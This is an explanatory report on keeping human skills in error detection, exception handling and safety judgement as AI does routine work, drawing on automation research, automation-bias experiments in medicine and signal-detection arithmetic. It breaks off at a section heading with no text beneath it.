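# Human competencies to preserve when AI does routine work: exception handling, error detection and safety judgement

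## What it means for people to own a skill when AI does the routine work

When an organisation automates a job, people usually keep some of the work. Machines take the frequent, predictable cases, while people monitor the machines, handle exceptions and stop the work when it becomes dangerous. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers who study how people and machines work together have worried that people get worse at these remaining duties once they no longer do the ordinary work. The same worry now applies to software teams, hospitals and offices that use AI.

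*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a team that maintains an important software service. Its engineers review each code change, but an AI service does much of the detailed checking. Reviews get faster, engineers less often have to diagnose a fault unaided, and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Then the checker goes down, or the software changes so much that part of it lies outside what the checker's makers validated. Work continues, because code can compile without the checker's analysis. The company plans for experienced staff to review the changes themselves in these cases, but this works only if they can still find the faults.

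The direct evidence of whether people own a skill is their *unaided performance*, meaning how well they do the task when the AI system is switched off or unavailable. A process diagram that includes reviewers doesn't show this. Last month's detection figures don't either, because they combine the work of the people and the AI checker. To measure it, a team has to turn the checker off and count the errors people catch.

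### The terms, applied to one team

*Routine work* means frequent cases that follow a known pattern and that an AI system now completes with little or no human effort. For the software team, this might be updating a library or renaming a field throughout the code. As AI improves, a change that once took an engineer an afternoon can become routine within a year.

An *exception* is a case that the usual procedure or the AI system does not handle, or handles wrongly. Unhandled cases are sometimes easy to spot because the tool returns an error or nothing at all. A case that the AI handles wrongly looks like routine work until somebody notices the mistake.

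Noticing, or *error detection*, means telling faulty work from acceptable work. Measuring it requires counting both the errors a reviewer catches and the false alarms the reviewer raises, because an engineer who rejected every change would catch every fault but also reject all the acceptable work.

*Safety judgement* means deciding under uncertainty whether to continue, stop or escalate when a wrong decision could cause serious harm. During the outage, someone has to choose between freezing all releases, which may delay an urgent security fix, and letting them through with less thorough checks. An engineer who is very good at finding faults can still be poor at safety judgement, because the decision must be made before anyone knows which changes are faulty.

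People can lack these abilities for two reasons. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, usually through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how acts of delegation that may each be reasonable, even efficient, together erode the skill. Gan and Gan cite a possible case from colonoscopy, where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths less often after AI detection was introduced. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people used to learn it. The team's newest engineer, hired after the checker was already running, may never have traced a serious fault alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises the possibility that users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) never build the foundations that expertise needs.

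During an outage, the lapsed expert and the newcomer may perform equally badly. The expert's decline is easier to detect because earlier assessments recorded a higher level. *AI as Teammate* also treats it as the more straightforward problem in principle, since the remedy is to restore the practice that AI displaced. The newcomer has no earlier score for comparison, and a refresher course will not help someone who never had the skill.

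### Ability and authority

A *human-owned competency* is an ability that an organisation's own staff can use without the AI system and have the authority to act on. A person can have the ability without the authority, or the reverse.

Suppose the team's most experienced engineer reads a change during the outage and sees that it will corrupt customer records. If releases go out on a timer and only a manager two levels up can halt them, the engineer recognizes the danger but has no authority to stop the release. The manager could stop it with one click but can't tell this change from the forty harmless ones around it. Together they might be a good safeguard, provided the engineer can reach the manager in time and the manager believes the warning.

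Researchers on human oversight make much the same distinction between ability and authority. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do so creates an illusion of human control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines an overseer as effective if and only if that person has causal power over the system, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority belongs mostly under causal power and ability mostly under epistemic access. The other two conditions rule out a reviewer who knows the work and has a working stop button but is incapacitated or unwilling to make the effort.

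European law already requires both parts. As Gan and Gan note, Article 26 of the EU AI Act obliges organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer can grant authority fairly easily by writing it into a job description. Competence is harder, and the Act does not specify how people should maintain it once AI does the routine work.

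The two parts may also affect each other. In a drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt, which may differ from how much they knew. Still, it seems plausible that reviewers who believe nothing depends on their review will put less effort into staying good at it. An employer who takes away their authority could therefore later lose their ability as well.

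### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the University College London psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement of why automation threatens ability. It is mainly about plants in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

A designer who regards human operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate them, and will leave them only the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that excludes the easy parts of the job. The operator's two remaining general duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it is not working correctly, to take over or call someone more experienced.

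Taking over a process is difficult for a person who has only been watching it. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator. Such a person also finds the plant's behavior harder to interpret, because a strange response might come from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

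Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators facing an unfamiliar fault have to work out a strategy from what they know about the process. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that they develop this sort of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback, so classroom theory does little without practical exercises. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had mostly learned by running plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. This problem is now called never-skilling when AI is the cause.

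An operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge called this working storage, a running set of predictions and decisions about the plant. It takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

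The remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is not working. Managers can make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

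Automation takes over the easy work, leaves people the monitoring and the hard cases, and removes the practice that used to prepare them for both. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who run them.

The parts of this argument need different evidence and different remedies. The claims about fading manual control and process knowledge concern skill, which practice restores. The half-hour limit and the unread log concern attention, and they would apply even to a fully skilled operator. Practice will not keep anyone alert through a quiet night shift, and although an alarm can make up for wandering attention, it does not help a person who no longer knows how to respond to it. Even a superb operator who has just arrived lacks working storage, the knowledge of the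 current state, and needs a proper handover to get it. Gan and Gan similarly distinguish a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated from an expert who has not followed events, and both from a reviewer who defers to the machine (automation bias).

Bainbridge raised a difficulty that none of these remedies addresses. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A human monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the original task, it is unclear how reliable that judgement is. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. More training does not solve this problem, which is the part of the paper most relevant to present-day AI.

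The rest applies unevenly to a software team. Fine control of timing has no close counterpart in reading code, although the point about knowledge and use seems to fit programmers as well as plant operators. The attention claim needs more adjustment. Bainbridge's operator watched a panel where nothing happened, whereas Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who face plans, tool calls and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review. These users approve one request after another until they stop looking closely. Their attention fails from overload and repetition, so the half-hour figure should not be applied to them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", but theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and does not test the claim.

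Bainbridge did not think that every human skill needs preserving. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Human skill matters most when the process cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and a person has enough time to do something useful. By the same reasoning, a software team that can automatically undo any bad release within a minute needs less unaided skill than a team whose mistakes are permanent.

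### How much of the work AI now does

The routine share of skilled work has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this by timing skilled professionals on a set of tasks and running AI agents on the same tasks. It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by September the company's own system could do well-defined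 research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. According to METR, a long horizon does not mean that AI can do whole jobs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can score. The people used for comparison are closer to new hires or freelancers than to someone who knows the project well. Success half the time is also an average across tasks. An agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest, so a reviewer would need to know which of these groups a task belonged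 to.

The same unevenness appears inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch AI's own capability index, but none met the group's standard for an employee.

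These gaps may close soon, and errors will become rarer as they do, but someone or something will still have to catch the ones that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software team ships 200 changes a month and one in 20 has a serious fault, so ten faults a month. A better model cuts the rate to one in 200. At the old volume that leaves one fault a month, which is a large gain. But if the team uses the cheaper labour to ship 2,000 changes a month, it is back to ten faults, each now hidden among about 200 changes instead of 20. And when one change represents several days of skilled work, a reviewer has far more to understand before approving it.

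A second AI system may well catch most of those faults, and for many kinds of work using one will be sensible. Bainbridge's question about alarms then applies to the second system, because someone has to notice when it stops working. OpenAI reports that people in its own laboratory still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They have the authority to pause, but whether they could recognise a reason to do so without an AI system pointing it out is a separate question. Better AI systems do not necessarily make organisations keener to maintain that ability. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker can reduce an organisation's incentive to pay for independent human skill.

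## How practised reviewers find errors, and why they miss them

To notice an error, a reviewer needs some idea of what the work should look like. Practised reviewers get that idea from the many cases they have handled, and they slow down where the work differs from what they expect. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) illustrates this with nurses. A novice works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times, while an experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour and often adjusts the care before the monitors register anything. In the software team, an engineer who has read hundreds of functions that delete records will find it odd when another one never checks who asked for the deletion, and can then work out whether this is a fault.

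Researchers disagree about how much of this is quick recognition and how much is slower analysis. Rousse and Scapini follow Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's model, in which experts in familiar situations mostly act without deliberating. Fernand Gobet, who studies expertise, objects that the model gives far too little weight to analysis and search. On either account, the reviewer needs experience of many earlier cases.

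Having seen many cases does not guarantee good judgement, however. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman came from a tradition that documents the biases of intuitive judgement, and Klein from one that studies skilled people making good decisions in the field, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the same cues go with the same outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to its accuracy.

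Reviewing AI output can lack both stable cues and reliable feedback. A new version of a model may make different mistakes from the old one, so the cues that revealed last year's errors may no longer work. Feedback is also uneven. An engineer who rejects a change soon learns whether the objection was sound, because somebody looks at the change again. If the engineer approves a faulty change, someone else may find the fault weeks later, or nobody may ever find it. A reviewer could therefore approve thousands of changes and learn very little about the errors they missed. Someone who writes the code finds out much sooner that it doesn't work.

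### Measuring error detection

A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable outputs they flag. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

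The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct work looks strange. The reviewer flags everything above a certain threshold of suspicion. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and acceptable outputs arouse:

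d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A reviewer who flags faulty and acceptable work at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many errors they catch.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides figures to test this. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with false ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the raters that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

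If a clear disagreement counts as a catch, the raters caught the 26 valid planted errors 44% of the time and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.13. A reviewer who caught 90% of errors with 1% false alarms would have a d′ of about 3.6.

If the same raters checked 1,000 AI outputs, of which 2% were wrong, they would catch about 9 of the 20 errors and also flag about 98 of the 980 correct outputs. Somebody would have to investigate 107 alarms to find 9 errors. In the experiment, about a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, so at the same detection and false-alarm rates nearly six in ten alarms would have been justified. Even with equally skilled raters, an alarm is much less likely to be correct when errors are rare.

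A manager who is unhappy with 9 out of 20 might tell the reviewers to be more suspicious. The table shows what happens if their sensitivity stays at 1.13 and only their threshold changes.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | about 4 | about 20 |
| 10% | 44% | about 9 | about 98 |
| 30% | 73% | about 15 | about 294 |

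When the reviewers are more suspicious, they catch six more errors but raise almost 200 more false alarms. To catch more errors without the extra false alarms, they have to become better at telling faulty work from sound work.

The value of 1.13 comes from one small experiment, and some of its features made errors easier to detect than in ordinary review. The raters had already formed their own view of every video, and the researchers excluded planted errors that a person could spot only with knowledge from outside the video. The errors were also large, and the raters caught 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, though, and the raters' own blind scores agreed only moderately, so reviewers of work with clearer right answers might do better.

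### What experience adds

If detecting errors depends on having seen many earlier cases, experienced people should resist wrong AI advice better than beginners. In several experiments they do, though the size of the difference varies widely.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8%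 for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, with less than three points between the novices and the most experienced readers. When the suggestions were wrong, the gap was more than 25 points, though even the most experienced readers got over half of those cases wrong. A hospital that tracked only its staff's accuracy with a good AI system would have seen only the smaller gap.

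These percentages do not apply directly to ordinary screening. As Sánchez points out, wrong suggestions were far more common than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Readers also saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

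Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents, ten early in their training and ten advanced. The residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. The early residents' accuracy was 77.3% when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. They also trusted the wrong estimates less, with a median confidence of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the early residents. One would expect this of people who can compare an estimate with their own judgement of the case.

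Differences in the materials may partly explain why fourth- and fifth-year residents held firm while very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment lost 37 points. The residents read descriptions, so if a report described a suspicious mass and the AI estimated a low risk, they could see the conflict in the text. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to see the mass first. The resident study is also small, and the early residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group even when the AI's estimate was correct, so wrong advice doesn't account for all their errors.

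### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine does not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers had found both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks with automated systems that predate the present generation of AI. The bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

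Reviewers can be misled as badly when an AI fails to flag a problem as when it raises a false alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The readers could often find these cancers without the AI, so lack of skill cannot explain the drop. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

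Advice from language models comes with reasons and sometimes references, which can make it more persuasive whether or not it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a model's help. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's advice 64.6% of the time.

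Physicians were much more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, when it came with a supporting citation. Without a citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time, and those who had been right gave in to wrong advice 8% of the time. With a citation, those figures rose to 77% and 65%, and the gap between them shrank from 26 points to 12. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they carried a citation, so other differences between the questions may explain part of this. Still, a reviewer who treats a reference as a sign of quality without opening it is relying on a cue that does not reliably separate good answers from bad ones.

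People also defer to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. A second human opinion could therefore mislead reviewers much as AI advice does if they see it before forming their own view.

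The size of the problem is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found automation bias "in its purest form" about 7% of the time, a much smaller effect than in the mammography experiment. The study did not find that time pressure made the bias more frequent, but it had too few cases to rule this out. There were signs that time pressure made the resulting errors more severe.

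AI can also bring a large overall benefit despite automation bias. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Experiments with planted errors look at the cases where the AI is wrong. When those cases are a small fraction of the total, people can handle them worse than before while the whole programme does better. Automation bias then matters most when the AI starts to fail more often and nobody has noticed yet.

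### Noticing an error and acting on it

Dong and colleagues found that the EduPanel raters often recognised a bad score without changing their own. The raters revised 21% of their ratings where EduPanel's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct.

In that experiment, leaving a rating unchanged was often right. The raters scored the videos before seeing EduPanel's scores and then revised their own, so someone who had scored a video accurately and then spotted a false AI score had nothing to correct. In most workplaces, by contrast, the AI's output goes out unless the reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who has doubts but does nothing lets the error through.

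The effort required affects whether people take that step. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 members of the public to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to make the correction were more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

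Error detection is hard to measure from the corrections people make, because a low count might mean either that reviewers can't see the errors or that reporting them takes too much work. If reporting is too much work, a simpler form might help more than further training.

### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for rare targets miss more of them and decide sooner that nothing is there (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in visual search, where a person looks for a particular object among others, as an airport screener looks for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.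 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* replicated the effect with people who searched for several kinds of target at once, and found that misses increased step by step as a target became rarer.

Targets are even rarer in real searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

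One explanation is that people raise their threshold. Someone who has looked at a hundred harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless too, and needs stronger evidence to call it suspicious. In the table above, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.13 who raised their threshold enough to cut false alarms from 10% to 2% would also catch 18% of errors instead of 44%, with no loss of skill.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the EduPanel raters had stopped paying attention for a quarter of the outputs and approved them all, their hit rate would fall to 33% and their false-alarm rate to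 7.5%. Their measured sensitivity (d′) would fall slightly, to 1.00, even though they were as good as before when they were paying attention, so a lower d′ doesn't prove that reviewers have lost skill.

The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only change that helped searchers find more rare targets was giving them occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and they received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

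Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering trials with known targets and immediate feedback through the task. Searchers then missed fewer rare targets, though the improvement was mainly for the kind of target that appeared often in these trials. Eye tracking suggested that they improved because their eyes went more readily to things that resembled the frequent probes. They looked at no more items than before and kept the same threshold. Employers can plant errors for the same purpose, but this result suggests that reviewers would mostly get better at finding the kinds of error that were planted.

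Rarer errors are still an improvement in themselves. The better coding model from the earlier example cuts serious faults from one change in 20 to one in 200. Suppose, pessimistically, that this lowers the engineers' hit rate from 44% to 18%. They would then miss about four faults in every 1,000 changes, down from 28. With ten times as many changes, though, they would miss 41, more than they did with the worse model at the original volume.

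Almost all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, often untrained people searching for letters on a screen. Someone reviewing code or a contract has to follow its logic as well as scan for visual patterns. The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to those jobs in some form, since expectation and boredom are not limited to visual search, but its size there is unknown.

### Do training and warnings help?

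A natural remedy is to teach people how AI systems go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by a research group in Lahore of 44 physicians who had already received such teaching. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

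Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. These averages differ by 11.6 points, but the researchers report a difference of 14.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Their figure is an *adjusted* difference, from a statistical model that estimates the effect of the flawed advice while allowing for other sources of variation in the scores. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, specifies a case-by-case comparison, so each physician contributes several scores that are not independent of one another. When a model makes such allowances, its estimate need not equal the difference between the raw averages.

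Both numbers probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it, because only three of the six cases contained errors and consulting ChatGPT was voluntary. If the flawed advice did no harm on the three cases without errors, the raw gap of 11.6 points overall means a loss of about 23 points on the three with them. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

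The trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune, but the course may still have helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, and, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a nudge that appeared while physicians worked. The 72 participants had all had AI training, and each assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the participants also saw the nudge, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from the average judgement of three language models from different families. The group with the nudge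 scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is useful for hospitals that use such systems, although the interval includes quite small effects. Qazi and colleagues present the nudge as a way to preserve clinical judgement, but the trial does not establish that it does. Three AI systems produce the traffic light, and a physician who distrusted every recommendation with a bad colour would score higher without getting better at finding errors. To learn whether the nudge improved the physicians' own judgement, researchers would have to test them again with the light switched off or sometimes wrong.

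### Can people oversee work they could not do themselves?

Some writers expect a new kind of overseer who knows how AI systems fail but could not do the underlying work. Rousse and Scapini call something close to this *orchestration expertise*. They describe practitioners who guide AI systems, judge the quality of results they could not have produced and take responsibility for them. If such people can oversee AI well, an organisation has much less reason to keep its own staff able to do the work.

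Some evidence suggests that being wary of AI helps people avoid its errors. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, a person's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of any demographic characteristic. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not merely rejecting everything. In Vicente and Matute's experiments with a medical setting, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings about an AI system's errors made people less likely to adopt its mistakes. Neither result required participants to be experts in the subject.

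Checking was easy in the emissions task, however, because the report contained a table where a careful person could look up the figure. Checking is much harder when nothing on the page gives the right answer. One of the videos in the EduPanel study explained meiosis, a form of cell division, and placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I. Cells actually copy their DNA before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Their teaching experience gave them no expectation about when DNA is copied, so the error did not stand out. EduPanel did flag the mistake, which shows that an AI system can sometimes make up for a reviewer's missing knowledge, but a person without that knowledge cannot tell whether the flag is right.

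Studies reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people also rely on AI more when its output is harder to check independently, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. Someone who couldn't do the work themselves will find most outputs hard to check. Training in the psychology of over-reliance doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. Sánchez's review finds that missing knowledge contributes to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive bias does, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results.

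If AI errors are similar across subjects, so that an invented reference looks much the same in law as in medicine, then by Kahneman and Klein's conditions a person who has seen hundreds of them, with feedback, can become an expert in spotting them. That expertise would lose value whenever a new model stopped making the familiar mistakes. Rousse and Scapini do not think that knowledge of AI can replace experience in a field. They argue that the judgement an orchestrator needs has come from entry-level work and apprenticeship, and that AI may be eroding both.

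These experiments don't settle the matter, because none compares the two kinds of reviewer directly. A good test would give the same outputs, with planted errors, to subject experts who have no AI training and to people trained to spot AI failures who don't know the subject, and then compare their d′. The result would most likely depend on the type of error. Trained generalists may do as well as experts at finding a total that doesn't add up or a quotation that is missing from its source, while only someone who knows cell biology will notice an error involving prophase I. Automated checks can find many errors of the first kind, so those that still reach a human reviewer may increasingly require knowledge of the subject to detect.

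## Handling the cases that fall outside the routine

No set of rules covers every case. Nobody can write a complete contract, one that states what each party owes the other in every possible situation, because foreseeing and negotiating every contingency is too difficult and expensive. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) applies this idea from economics to the policies that companies now ask AI systems to carry out. It also cites research on business processes in which exceptions the designers had not planned for were "surprisingly frequent".

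To handle an exception, someone has to notice that the case is unusual, work out why, choose a response the rules don't supply, and record what happened so that the rules can change. A person can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. Suppose a home insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, and an AI system settles the ordinary ones and passes the unusual ones to staff.

### Noticing that a case is unusual

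Suppose that 50 of the day's 1,000 claims are exceptions, that the AI flags 45 of them and, for simplicity, that it never flags an ordinary claim. It then clears the other 955 claims, including five exceptions. One of the five might be for water damage in a house the owner had let to lodgers, a situation the policy doesn't mention. The staff may handle the 45 flagged claims perfectly and never see the other five.

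The insurer could have someone read a random 2% of the cleared claims, which is about 19 a day. Only one cleared claim in 191 is a missed exception, so the sample will contain one about every ten working days, and the reader still has to recognise it. The table shows how many missed exceptions a reader would find in larger samples over a month of 20 working days, first if the reader catches every error and then if the reader catches 44%, as the raters in the EduPanel experiment did.

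| Share of cleared claims read | Claims read per day | Found per month, perfect reader | Found per month, 44% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 19 | 2 | about 1 |
| 10% | about 96 | 10 | about 4 |
| 20% | 191 | 20 | about 9 |
| 100% | 955 | 100 | 44 |

The last column is probably optimistic, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the planted errors in that experiment were common.

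With a small sample, the insurer would also be slow to notice that the AI had become worse. Suppose an update doubles the missed exceptions from five a day to ten. A reviewer who caught every missed exception in the 2% sample would then find four a month on average instead of two. But even without the update, the reviewer would find four or more in about one month in seven by chance, and after it, they would still find two or fewer in about a quarter of months. The insurer could need several months to be confident that anything had changed.

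Complaints will reveal some missed exceptions sooner, but mostly wrongly refused claims, because customers whom the AI overpaid have no reason to call. The insurer can also check claims that look risky, such as very large ones. This finds more problems per claim read, but only the kinds somebody already suspected. The random sample is less efficient, but it can find problems nobody suspected, such as the lodgers.

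Working only on flagged claims may also make staff worse at noticing unusual ones, because they no longer see ordinary claims to compare them with. Ordinary claims also change as builders raise their prices and repair methods improve. A handler whose idea of a normal kitchen repair is three years old may query a fair bill or accept one that omits a step every competent builder now takes. A newcomer who starts in the flagged queue has not learned what an ordinary claim looks like.

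This is an inference from how people acquire expertise. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links sustained use of automation to weaker recognition of abnormal cases, but that research does not isolate the effect of seeing only flagged work. If the inference is right, the insurer's sample check has a problem too, because the people it would naturally ask to read those 19 claims no longer see ordinary claims. Reading the sample every day might help restore their sense of what is normal, which would be a reason to share the job among them.

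### Obstacles that the AI does not report

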